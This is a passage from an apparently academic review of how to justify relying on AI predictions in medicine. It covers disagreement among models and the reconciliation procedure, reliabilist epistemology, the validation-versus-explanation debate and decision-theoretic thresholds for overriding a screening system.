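An institution with several equally good models can let them vote, pick one at random, or use their answer only when they all agree and pass the remaining cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues found that groups of models under this last rule were more accurate on the cases they answered. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that small groups can still differ from one another, so some arbitrariness remains.

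Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring systems, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk from 17% to 31%. The policy mainly exchanges one kind of error for another, and its appeal depends on whom each error harms. The same rule would be harmful at the screening clinic. If the two versions of its system missed different patients, clearing everyone whom either version cleared would miss 40 ill people instead of 20.

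Reconcile, a more ambitious procedure that Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein published in 2023, uses disagreement between models to find and correct their errors. Suppose two models disagree about 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients. The first gives them an average risk of 30% and the second 10%. Nobody can observe a single patient's probability, but the clinic can count how many of the 1,000 were ill. If 12% were, the first model is clearly wrong about these patients as a group. The procedure lowers that model's prediction for each of them by 18 percentage points, then looks for another set of patients on whom the models still disagree.

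Each correction makes a model more accurate, as measured by the usual Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Correcting a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of all patients by an amount $\Delta$ lowers the score by $\mu\Delta^2$, which here is $0.1 \times 0.18^2 = 0.003$. The corrections must eventually end, because each one lowers the score by at least a fixed amount and the score cannot fall below zero. By then the models differ by more than a chosen margin on less than a chosen share of patients.

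In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income and reoffending. The theoretical limit averaged about 2,800 rounds of correction, but no run needed more than seven. The measured disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases.

"Disagreement" in these experiments meant a gap of more than 20 percentage points. Two models could estimate one patient's risk at 0.14% and 0.85%, or even 5% and 20%, and still count as agreeing. An institution can set a smaller margin, but it then needs far more data to show which model is wrong.

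The same trade-off limits what the procedure can guarantee for minorities. Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate for a large enough group, reconciliation transfers most of that accuracy to the other model. With a margin $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated share of disagreement $\alpha$, the group must make up at least $\sqrt{4\varepsilon + 3\alpha}$ of the population. Their experiments use a margin of 20 points and a share of 5%, so the group would have to be at least 97% of the population. To cover a group of one in ten, the clinic could use a margin of 0.1 points and a share of 0.2%, but this would require very many records. Accuracy for small groups may be better in practice than the proof guarantees, but the clinic would have to check.

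When there are more than two models, the corrections bring them close to each other, but the result also depends on the order of the corrections, which is arbitrary. On one set of income data, Behzad and colleagues got a final error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

The procedure's most important limitation is that it cannot detect a mistake that all the models make. If both versions of the screening system gave "0.21%" for every cleared patient, they would agree perfectly and both would understate the group's risk. To find the error, someone would have to suspect that the group was different and compare its outcomes with the prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues saw shared errors in their chest X-ray models, which all gave the same wrong answer on some images.

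Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, also tried to correct errors that models share. Their version of pairwise reconciliation, applied to 25 models at a time, cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8%. For shared errors, they added a step called local patching, which adjusts each model's predictions after comparing them with the outcomes of similar people. Local patching reduced the average gap between a prediction and similar people's outcomes by 6% to 14%, while reconciliation alone reduced it by 1% to 5%.

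Those percentages are weak evidence that the risk figures became more accurate, because extreme predictions score better on this measure. If 30% of similar patients are ill, predicting 30% for each of them gives an average gap of 0.42 from their outcomes, while predicting 0% gives 0.30. Local patching also requires someone to decide which patients count as similar, which brings back the reference class problem.

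Haghighat and colleagues' remaining technique carries a risk for unusual patients. It finds records whose outcomes contradict what nearly all the models predict, treats them as outliers and changes them. This makes sense if the records are wrong, but an ill member of the clinic's group whose disease doesn't show on a scan would also look like an outlier. Changing her record to "healthy" would make the models agree more closely by removing the evidence that they miss people like her.

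## Whether a good track record justifies believing one output

A clinician who reads "clear" on a screen has a record of how the system did on other people, but she usually can't see how it reached its answer about her patient. Philosophers have asked when a belief formed this way is justified, and doctors and ethicists have asked whether she also needs an explanation of the output before she may use it.

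### Reliable processes

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with normal eyesight who sees a cup in good light is justified in believing that it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. A belief about which horse will win a race isn't justified if it is only a guess, even if it turns out to be true. Under this theory, called process reliabilism, the process must actually be reliable, but the believer doesn't have to know that it is.

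This makes the theory attractive for AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sets out a version called computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" can mean accurate enough for the purpose. People need what Durán calls reliability indicators to make an algorithm reliable and to show that it is.

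Some indicators are technical, such as low error rates, good validation results and the past success of the methods used. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Other indicators concern the link with established science. BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19 by using a system that connects diseases, genes and drugs. Durán thinks this suggestion had better support than the same suggestion from a program that only found patterns in data, because the system drew on accepted biology. The remaining indicators are social, such as debate among experts and attempts to replicate results. Durán admits he has no general method for weighing one indicator against another.

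He also takes reliability to be a tendency rather than a past frequency. The frequency is the share of past answers that were right, whereas the tendency is how well the system would do across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't come up. A system that has only read sharp scans could have a perfect record and still do poorly across that range. A new system could be highly reliable before it has any record. A validation study measures a frequency, and inferring a tendency from it requires the assumptions about sampling and conditions of use that earlier sections examined.

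In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) treat good past results as one of several indicators of reliability, and they attribute reliability to the process rather than to any single use of it. The fact that the screening system missed 20 patients therefore doesn't show that it is unreliable.

Durán holds that a good score is not enough to justify believing an output. One of his examples is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that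 overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán argues that the network still does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection with any established knowledge about either.

Durán's verdict seems right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition. If the network gave true answers most of the time, the definition would appear to justify believing them whatever criminologists thought. A better objection is that the good score may not reflect a lasting tendency to give true answers, and he wonders himself whether it would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. A "criminal" label would also be much less likely to be correct in ordinary use, for the same reason as the screening system's flags. If 1% of a population were convicted or wanted, and the network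 classified 95% of them and 95% of everyone else correctly, 84% of the people it labelled criminal would be neither. Reliabilists can therefore reject the network without making scientific theory a separate requirement, by treating the lack of any theory as a warning that the score may not hold up.

### Validation and explanation

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm describes two positions on when clinicians may use an opaque system. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using its output if the system has passed validation to the same safety and reliability standards as drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she receives an after-the-fact explanation that enables her to understand why the system gave that output.

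On the Validation View, validation is sufficient to justify believing an output, while on the Explanation View an explanation is necessary. The two views therefore conflict only over validated systems that come without explanations. One can also reject both. A clinician might need not only the validation but also some reason to think it covered patients like hers, and still not need to know how the system works.

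Alex London published an influential defence of validation in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) quotes his warning that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones can leave diseases undiagnosed. In a screening example, an explainable system that detected only 80% of ill patients would miss 40 people, while the more accurate system would miss 20. Durán and Karin Jongsma likewise argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it. They say computational reliabilism answers the problem of opacity although it "makes no attempts to solve it".

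Supporters of the Explanation View start from the clinician's responsibilities. Holm argues that she has to weigh the evidence, fit it into a fuller picture of the patient and defend her reasoning, which she can't do with evidence she doesn't understand. He also cites research in which clinicians were reluctant to use systems that gave no explanation. Their reluctance may explain why hospitals adopt such systems slowly, but the research doesn't show that it is reasonable.

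Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "justified". Buijsman separates justification for believing an output from justification for using a system where mistakes are costly. In the screening example, a flagged patient has a 26.9% chance of disease, which is too low to justify believing that the patient is ill but high enough to justify ordering the follow-up test.

### The drug analogy

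The best-known argument for the Validation View compares AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs although nobody knows how they work, because randomized trials have shown that they work. London pointed out that medical AI, like these drugs, relies on associations, has little theory behind it, and is opaque. If trials are enough to justify using these drugs, the argument goes, they should be enough for AI too.

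Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept the similarities but think the inference is too hasty. Experience has shown that drug trials work in spite of these three features, not because of them. The shared features are therefore a good reason to try similar methods on AI, but they don't guarantee success.

Such trials are possible. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one by Lång and colleagues (2023), which randomly assigned 80,033 women having mammograms to have them read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI system significantly reduced the staff's workload. This supports using the system together with a person, which is what the trial tested.

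The analogy also supports less than it first seems to, because a trial validates a molecule together with the conditions for using it. Kimmelman and London, whose account Ratti and Zuchowski adopt, argue that a drug is therapeutic only under particular conditions. Researchers have to find the right dose, timing and accompanying treatments, and learn which patients the drug helps and which it might harm. A doctor then judges whether her own patient meets those conditions. A drug that works reliably in the trial may not do so in a new setting.

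Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package of information for AI. It would cover the data used to build the system, the quality of input it needs, the equipment it runs on, the people trained to use it, the performance measures and the intended tasks. A clinic could then compare its own conditions with the tested ones. The analogy supports the Validation View well if "validated" means validated for specified conditions, but it doesn't support the idea that a validated system's output is good enough for any patient scanned.

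Drugs and diagnoses also differ in what the doctor needs to believe. Suppose a drug relieves pain in 30 of every 100 patients and does no harm to the others. A doctor can reasonably prescribe it while believing that it probably won't help this patient, and can stop it if it doesn't. But a clinic that sends a cleared patient home is relying on the claim that the patient is healthy, and if that's false, the clinic may not find out until symptoms appear. The drug analogy therefore does more to justify acting on something doctors can't explain than to justify believing something about one patient.

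### Choosing a treatment

Holm's main case against relying on validation alone comes from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor knows that the system is accurate but can't tell her why this treatment is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm argues that the doctor therefore can't give the woman what she needs for shared decision-making, in which a doctor and patient discuss the options and the evidence in light of the patient's values.

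Holm limits his conclusion to decisions of this kind. He allows that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because validation has shown it to be accurate and reliable. The screening clinic could accept this, because a clearance is a factual claim and most healthy people would not want an invasive test.

The case is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the woman needs to know how the system works internally. She needs to know how long people like her tend to live after each treatment, how often the cancer returns, what the side effects are like and how confident anyone can be in this information. She also needs to know what the system counted as a good result, because it may have ranked the treatments by survival alone, and she might accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid losing both breasts. A list of the test results that most influenced the ranking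 might not tell her any of this, but she could learn much of it from good studies of the treatments, even if the system stayed opaque.

Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who may reject a treatment because it would end an activity she cares about, or because of her religion. No prediction, however accurate, can replace that judgement. This is equally true of a system that anyone can understand, so the example is an argument against letting predictions determine the decision, not for explaining them.

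Buijsman reaches a similar position. In his view, people need an explanation of the final decision, and they can have one even if an opaque system assisted, provided the humans did more than check its answers. The woman's doctor might use the system to find overlooked options, then recommend one for reasons the doctor can state and defend without mentioning the system.

### Over which cases reliability is measured

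Reliabilists also have to say which cases count when they measure reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows that they can't count every possible input. Most possible images are meaningless static, and an image classifier will often give them a label anyway. It can also misclassify realistic images. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) tested a system on vehicles turned to unusual angles, and it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It labelled an overturned school bus as a snowplough and a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. If all these cases counted, almost no image system would be reliable, and nobody would be justified in believing one, even about an ordinary photograph of a bus.

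Reliability becomes trivial if it is measured over too narrow a range of cases. Someone who always adds two numbers when asked to multiply them will get 2 × 2 right. Her method is perfectly reliable on that question alone, but she isn't justified in believing the answer. Choosing a reference class to estimate one patient's risk raises a similar difficulty, since a class that contains only that patient doesn't help.

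Buijsman proposes measuring reliability only on inputs similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes, and only on beliefs with similar content. He illustrates the first limit with programs that infer gender from photographs of faces, one of which was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group it handled worst. On his account, someone can be justified in believing the program's answer about a white man but not its answer about a member of that other group. The limit on content matters because a program may recognise teapots well and printers badly.

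The screening example shows why the content of an output matters, and that Buijsman's rule needs care. Overall, 94.9% of the system's answers are right, but only 26.9% of its flags are. Buijsman's rule measures accuracy across all cases where the system gave a certain answer or should have given it. For flags, these are the 670 flagged people and the 20 ill people it missed. The system was right about 180 of these 690, or 26%, so the rule correctly shows that a flag is poor grounds for believing that someone is ill. For clearances, the cases are the 9,330 cleared people and the 490 healthy people wrongly flagged. The system was right about 9,310 of these 9,820, or 94.8%. But a cleared patient has a 99.79% chance of being healthy, and the 490 false flags have no bearing on her. The predictive value is therefore the better measure for a decision about one output.

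"Similar" is also vague. The 1,000 patients whose disease is harder to see may have scans that look much like everyone else's, so judging similarity by the scans alone could hide their higher risk. Buijsman accepts that the range must be neither too wide nor too narrow, but gives no rule for finding the right size.

Buijsman adds that the reliability must not be accidental. In an example he takes from David Henderson and Terence Horgan, a region is full of fake barns, but every yellow building there happens to be a real barn. Fortuna, who has seen only one barn, a yellow one, believes that every yellow building is a barn. In this region she is always right, but only by luck. An AI system can be reliable without such luck if its developers trained it on cases like the ones it now handles. Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental reliability for later work.

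### Whether higher stakes demand more reliability

An algorithm that is right "most of the time" could be wrong 49% of the time, which would be unacceptable in a cancer test. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known pair of examples in which a man drives past his bank on Friday, sees a long queue and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers the bank being open on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say that he knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, many would say that he doesn't know and ought to check, although his memory is the same in both cases.

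Such a standard would affect which clearances staff at the clinic could accept. A cleared patient has a 99.15% probability of being healthy if they belong to the group whose disease is harder to see, and a 99.86% probability if they don't. If the standard were 99%, staff could accept clearances for patients in and outside the group. If it rose to 99.5%, because the disease was more dangerous or the follow-up test became safer, they could accept clearances only for patients outside the group.

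Other philosophers deny that the stakes affect whether a belief is justified. They can say that the clinician is justified in believing that the group member is healthy but not in skipping a safe test, since even a small chance of a serious disease is reason enough to do one. The clinician should do the test on either account. The second account seems simpler because it doesn't imply that the evidence for a patient's health becomes less convincing when someone invents a safer procedure. Whichever account is right, the clinic needs to set separate standards for missed cases and false alarms because the two errors have different consequences.

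Schmidt and Blatt also think that people must give fuller reasons for trusting a system when the stakes are higher. Trusting a spelling checker needs little justification. Their own example is a robot that police could send into a building to look for a radioactive bomb. A commander who relied on it should be able to say much more than that it usually works.

### Using a reliable system or knowing that it is reliable

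Suppose two clinicians use the same reliable screening system. One has read a sound validation study that covers her patients, and the other trusts the system because its interface looks professional. If justification depends only on the system's reliability, both are justified in believing it when it clears a patient. But the second clinician would have trusted a bad system just as readily, so most people would want to distinguish between them.

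Goldman's theory defines when a belief is justified and isn't meant to tell people which sources to trust. Someone choosing a system needs such guidance, because she can judge whether the system is reliable only from her own evidence. Schmidt and Blatt note that Durán and Formanek's theory already requires explicit reasons to think that a process is reliable, so it combines reliability with access to evidence. Similarly, by the definition of a justified decision used for the screening clinic, the second clinician's decision is justified only if she had adequate evidence available, for instance because the hospital had checked the study and approved the system for these patients.

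It is unrealistic to require every user to examine the evidence personally. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, notes that a user at the moment of decision can't run thousands of security tests or check the training data for unfairness, so she may have to rely on certificates from auditors or regulators. On Ferrario's account, her confidence in a system is justified if she formed it in a way that tends to produce confidence matching how trustworthy systems are. A doctor who trusts every certified system meets this condition if certified systems usually deserve that much trust, but not if the certifier approves every system submitted to it.

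Schmidt and Blatt also give certifiers a central role. They argue that certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, how these interact, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Some transparency is therefore still necessary, though more for the certifier than for the doctor. They think people in liberal democracies will usually be justified in trusting certifiers, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct. This assumption is optimistic when the information needed to expose misconduct is confidential.

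They also argue that the reliable process has to include the user. In their example, a robot's display labels an object "door, 100%". A novice is certain that it is a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The novice's way of forming beliefs could be unreliable and the engineer's reliable, even though both saw the same output. A reliable system may also have little effect on what people believe. Buijsman cites a study by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86% of the time. People were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their first answer in 72% of their disagreements with the system.

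### Defeaters

A clinician with excellent grounds for trusting a system may learn something about the case or the system that removes or weakens the justification for relying on an output. Philosophers call such information a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that the output is wrong, such as a biopsy that finds cancer in a patient the system had cleared. Others mean that the system's good record no longer supports this output, though the output may still be right.

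A corrupted input breaks that connection. If staff discover that the scan belonged to someone else, the clearance is not evidence about their own patient, and her risk returns from 0.21% to the 2% that applied before any scan. If a patient moved during the scan, the image may still be usable, but the validation results apply only if the study included images of similar quality. Some corruptions are impossible to see. Buijsman describes a system that labelled a photograph of a yellow bus an ostrich after someone had made small changes to the image. If nobody could reasonably have noticed such a change, relying on the output may still be justified, even though the output is incorrect.

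The evidence that a system is reliable may also not cover an unusual patient. After BenevolentAI's system suggested baricitinib for COVID-19, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might weaken the body's defence against other viruses, especially in patients whose immune systems were already impaired. A doctor treating such a patient would need more evidence than the system's general success to justify following its suggestion.

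Durán's other, less obvious medical example is a model studied by Caruana and colleagues, which gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk score. The score was statistically accurate, but it reflected the different care these patients received. A doctor who took it to mean that asthma made pneumonia less dangerous might send a patient home without the treatment that had kept the risk low. The defeater here concerns what the output means rather than how often it is right.

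A system's known limitations can give someone reason to doubt an output even when the case looks ordinary. In Schmidt and Blatt's example, a robot maps radiation in a building. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it may miss contamination that has spread through a laboratory. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays. A police officer who knows this has good reason to doubt a clean map of a contaminated laboratory, while an officer who was never told may trust it completely. The first officer's belief would be better justified because she knows when to doubt the robot, even though neither officer could explain how it draws the map.

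Weak spots can also develop over time. Credit card fraud detection programs used to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. When the pandemic began, many honest customers started buying it, so these purchases were no longer a good sign of fraud. Bank staff who noticed the change had reason to doubt these alerts before anyone had measured the new error rate.

A system's output may not reveal a defeater. The image program that mistook a scooter for a parachute did so with high confidence. Users therefore have to learn about weak spots from the people who tested the system, and they need some way to recognize when a case involves one, such as a check of image quality or a note in the patient's record. A defeater weakens the case for relying on the output but doesn't show what to do instead.

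The Validation View, as Holm states it, is too simple. A clinician who knows that the scan belongs to another patient isn't justified in using the output, however well validated the system is. Supporters of the view can repair it by adding that the clinician must have no undefeated reason to doubt this particular output. They don't need to require that she understand why the system produced it.

### Explanations produced after the fact

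An explanation could help a clinician find defeaters if it showed that a system had relied on the wrong thing. Most systems can't supply one directly, so developers use a separate method to construct an explanation afterwards. For an image, the method may produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output. For a patient's record, a method called LIME can fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar cases. In Durán's example of a flu prediction, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

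Critics object that a post hoc explanation may misstate why the model produced its output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out this criticism before replying to it. Cynthia Rudin argued that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. If so, any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, but it may still be right about a particular patient.

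More troublingly, the explanation may match the model's answers but not its reasons. Suppose nearly all patients with a cough also have a fever. An explanation might attribute the model's answers to the cough when the model uses only the fever. The explanation would match the model's answers for almost every patient, but not for one who has a cough and a normal temperature.

Experiments also support the critics. Hatherley and colleagues report that researchers obtained reassuring explanations even from untrained models. In another study, explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Other researchers found that explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a machine's answer without checking it, and that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on an irrelevant pattern. Holm explains that even an accurate heat map shows only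 which part of a lung mattered, not which features there affected the model's output. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the features they would have looked for themselves.

Holm replies that useful explanations don't have to be exact. The ideal gas law leaves out much of what real gas molecules do, yet it helps people understand and predict how gases behave. The comparison is limited, because scientists have established when the gas law is accurate enough to use, and Holm accepts that the developers of explanation methods still have to do the same for their methods.

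Hatherley and colleagues rely more on results. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system and heat maps than with the system alone. With the heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors already rely on explanations from human experts, who often can't accurately report how they reached a judgement, and that it is unfair to hold machines to a higher standard.

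That last argument is weaker than the others. A doctor can question a colleague, ask what would change her mind and learn over the years when to doubt her. A heat map allows much less of this. The radiology result is better evidence, but it concerns one task and one kind of explanation, and in other studies explanations made teams perform worse. Hatherley and colleagues accept that more research is needed on when explanations help.

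Their defence also changes what explanations are for. If heat maps are worth having because they make radiologists more accurate, they are tools that need validation like any other. This gives little support to the claim that nobody is justified in using an output without an explanation, and Hatherley and colleagues do not make that claim. They regard explanations as one aid among several, along with information about a system's reliability, its training data and the unusual cases it handles badly. The last of these may be the most useful to a clinician worried about defeaters.

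### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of the Validation View should accept the results of trials that test whether explanations improve decisions. If clinicians with explanations consistently made better decisions than clinicians using the same system without them, these supporters would have reason to favour providing explanations, because they care about outcomes. The trials would have to measure decisions about patients, since people can feel more confident without being right more often. Repeated trials that found no benefit or harm from explanations would count against using them as a safeguard.

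Researchers could also test whether an explanation is faithful. If a heat map indicates that a shadow caused a flag, they can remove the shadow from the image and see whether the flag disappears. Explanations that regularly passed such tests would answer much of the critics' complaint, although doctors would still have to show that the explanations helped them.

For Holm, validation may be enough where patients and doctors don't have to weigh the options together, so better accuracy could justify relying on a system for some uses. It wouldn't settle the choice of a breast cancer treatment. If a trial showed that women who follow the system's ranking live longer on average, a patient could still reasonably ask what she would gain by losing both breasts. Her doctor can answer with the evidence about each treatment, even if no one can explain how the system ranked them.

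## When to follow the system and when to override it

When the system clears a patient, the clinician can send him home or refer him for the follow-up test anyway. The decision depends on both his risk of being ill and how much harm each possible mistake would do, because the two mistakes aren't equally harmful.

### The risk at which to refer

Suppose the clinic judges that missing an ill patient is 50 times as bad as referring a healthy one. Count an unneeded referral as a cost of 1 and a missed illness as a cost of 50. If a patient's risk is $p$, sending him home has an expected cost of $50p$, and referring him has an expected cost of $1-p$. The clinic should refer him when

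$$50p > 1-p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 1.96\%$$

A cleared patient has a risk of 0.21%, so the expected loss is about 0.11 if the clinic sends him home and almost 1 if it refers him. For a flagged patient, whose risk is 26.9%, the expected loss is 13.4 if the clinic sends him home and 0.73 if it refers him. The clinic is therefore justified in following the system in both cases.

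The clinic doesn't need a precise estimate to reach this conclusion. At the low end of the interval for the system's sensitivity, where it misses about 35 of the 200 ill patients, a cleared patient's risk is about 0.37%, still less than a fifth of the threshold. Patients whose disease is harder to see on a scan have a risk of 0.85% after a clearance, or 1.6% on the pessimistic estimate, and both figures are also below the threshold. If a missed illness were 300 times as bad as an unneeded referral, the threshold would fall to 0.33%. The best estimate of an average cleared patient's risk would then be below the threshold and the pessimistic estimate above it, so the clinic would need a larger study.

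The same arithmetic gives the value of the system. Without scans, everyone's risk would be 2%, just above the threshold, so the clinic would refer all 10,000 people, 9,800 of them unnecessarily. Following the system leads to 490 unneeded referrals and 20 missed patients. Since each missed patient counts as 50 unneeded referrals, the total harm is equivalent to 1,490 unneeded referrals. If a patient's clearance turns out to rest on someone else's scan, his risk is back at 2%, so the clinic should refer him.

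The figure of 50 is a judgement about harm, which no validation study can supply. A patient who dreads the invasive test may reasonably prefer a lower figure, which means accepting a higher risk.

### When new information justifies an override

Suppose a cleared patient mentions a symptom that 30% of ill people have and 3% of healthy people have. The symptom is ten times as common among the ill, so it multiplies the odds of illness by ten. Among cleared people the odds are 20 to 9,310. With the symptom they become 200 to 9,310, a risk of about 2.1%. That is above the threshold, so the clinician is justified in overriding the clearance.

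Counting patients gives the same answer. About 6 of the 20 ill patients the system missed have the symptom, as do about 279 of the 9,310 healthy people it cleared. So about 6 of the 285 cleared people with the symptom, or about 2.1%, are ill.

This calculation assumes the symptom adds information the system did not already use. If the system received the symptom as an input, the clinician would be counting it twice. Double counting can also happen when the system receives only the scan. Suppose the symptom appears mainly in advanced disease, which is easy to see on a scan. The system will have flagged most of the ill people who have the symptom, and perhaps only 2 of the 20 patients it missed will have it. The risk for a cleared patient with the symptom is then 2 in 281, or 0.7%, and the override is no longer justified. To find out whether the symptom adds information, a clinic has to follow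 up cleared patients who have it.

Because 2.1% is so close to the threshold, other details matter too. The symptom raises the patient's risk to 7.9% if he belongs to the group whose disease is harder to see, but only to 1.4% if he doesn't.

Overriding a flag takes much stronger evidence. The odds that a flagged patient is ill are 180 to 490, and the evidence would have to reduce them by a factor of more than 18 to bring the risk below the threshold. The clinician who dismissed flags because his patients looked well would be justified only if at most one in 18 flagged patients who are ill looks well.

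A justified override usually turns out to be unnecessary. If the clinic refers all 285 people with the symptom whom the system cleared, it finds 6 who are ill but also tests 279 who are healthy, so about 98% of these overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. The share of correct decisions falls from 94.9% to 92.2%, but total harm also falls, from 1,490 to 1,469, because 6 missed illnesses are worse than 279 unneeded referrals.

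### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

The clinic's policy would look bad if judged by how often its overrides proved right, even though it does more good than harm. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names the two standards involved. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that is right and rejects advice that is wrong. Under the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if she accepts advice whenever the system can be expected to do better than she would, and otherwise rejects it.

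Fok and Weld's main example is a bank that receives two loan applications with identical details. The system predicts that neither borrower will default, and the loan officer accepts both predictions. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, her reliance on the system was appropriate for the first borrower and inappropriate for the second, though nothing she could have known distinguished them. Fok and Weld also object that this standard can't be applied until the outcome is known. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the system, this seems clearly appropriate, and it doesn't become inappropriate if the answer turns out to be one of the system's rare mistakes.

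Strategy grading requires deciding what information the expectation may rest on. If it rests only on past records, the person should always defer to whichever has the better record, herself or the system, and the pair can never beat the better one working alone. She can do better by using features of the case, as an experienced photographer does when he overrides automatic exposure in snow because he knows it goes wrong there. She can also use the advice itself. If the system hardly ever gives false positives, she can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones.

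Whether to follow or override the system should depend on the expected harms and benefits of each choice, as the clinic's threshold does. Fok and Weld say the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be right, but that needs amending when some mistakes are worse than others. The clinician who dismisses every flag is right 73% of the time, so a rule based only on the chance of being right would favour him over the system.

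Most experiments still judge reliance by whether the advice proved right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and found three definitions of appropriate reliance, all of which depend on whether the advice was right. Ten papers checked whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten also recorded each person's first answer, to separate people who changed their minds because of the advice from those who already agreed with it. The remaining two examined whether the system's influence had made decisions better or worse.

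Researchers tend to grade outcomes rather than strategies largely because outcomes are easier to grade. They need only the advice, the decision and the right answer. To grade a strategy, they must estimate how well the person and the system would each do on similar cases, and deciding which cases count as similar raises the reference class problem again.

Outcome grading has advantages besides convenience, though. Luck tends to even out over many cases, so if two people see the same advice and one accepts far more of the wrong answers, the difference probably reflects how they use the advice. When people can check an answer themselves, accepting a wrong one is often an avoidable mistake. Expectations about a system's accuracy also depend on past outcomes. The clinic knows that a clearance is usually right only because investigators once counted how often clearances were wrong.

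A good score on this standard doesn't guarantee good decisions, even over many cases. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they answer for themselves, and Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Overall, Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%, yet both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance.

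### Measuring what poor reliance costs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to put strategy grading into numbers. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the system's, since otherwise nobody can tell whom she followed. The share of these cases in which she goes with the system is her reliance level:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{final answer} = \text{system's answer} \mid \text{the two answers differ}]$$

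The results of a person who chooses between her own answer and the system's can be compared with those of an ideal decision-maker facing the same choice. The rational baseline $R_0$ is the expected result of the better of two fixed policies, always following the system or always following the person. The rational benchmark $R$ is the best expected result available to someone who uses all the information in each case. The difference, $\Delta = R - R_0$, is the most that combining the person and the system can add.

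Suppose a clinician and a system give opposite answers on 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right about each. The system is right on 48 of the 60 sharp scans. On the 40 blurred scans, the system is right 12 times and the clinician 28 times. Always following the system gives 60 right decisions and always following the clinician gives 40, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. Following the system on the sharp scans and the clinician on the blurred ones gives $48 + 28 = 76$, which is the benchmark. Combining them can therefore add 16 right decisions, and the ideal reliance level is 60% because the system should be followed on 60 of the 100 scans.

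A clinician can fall short by following the system too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong cases. To separate these losses, Guo and colleagues calculate a further benchmark, $R^m$, which is the best result possible for someone with her reliance level. If $B$ is her actual result, then

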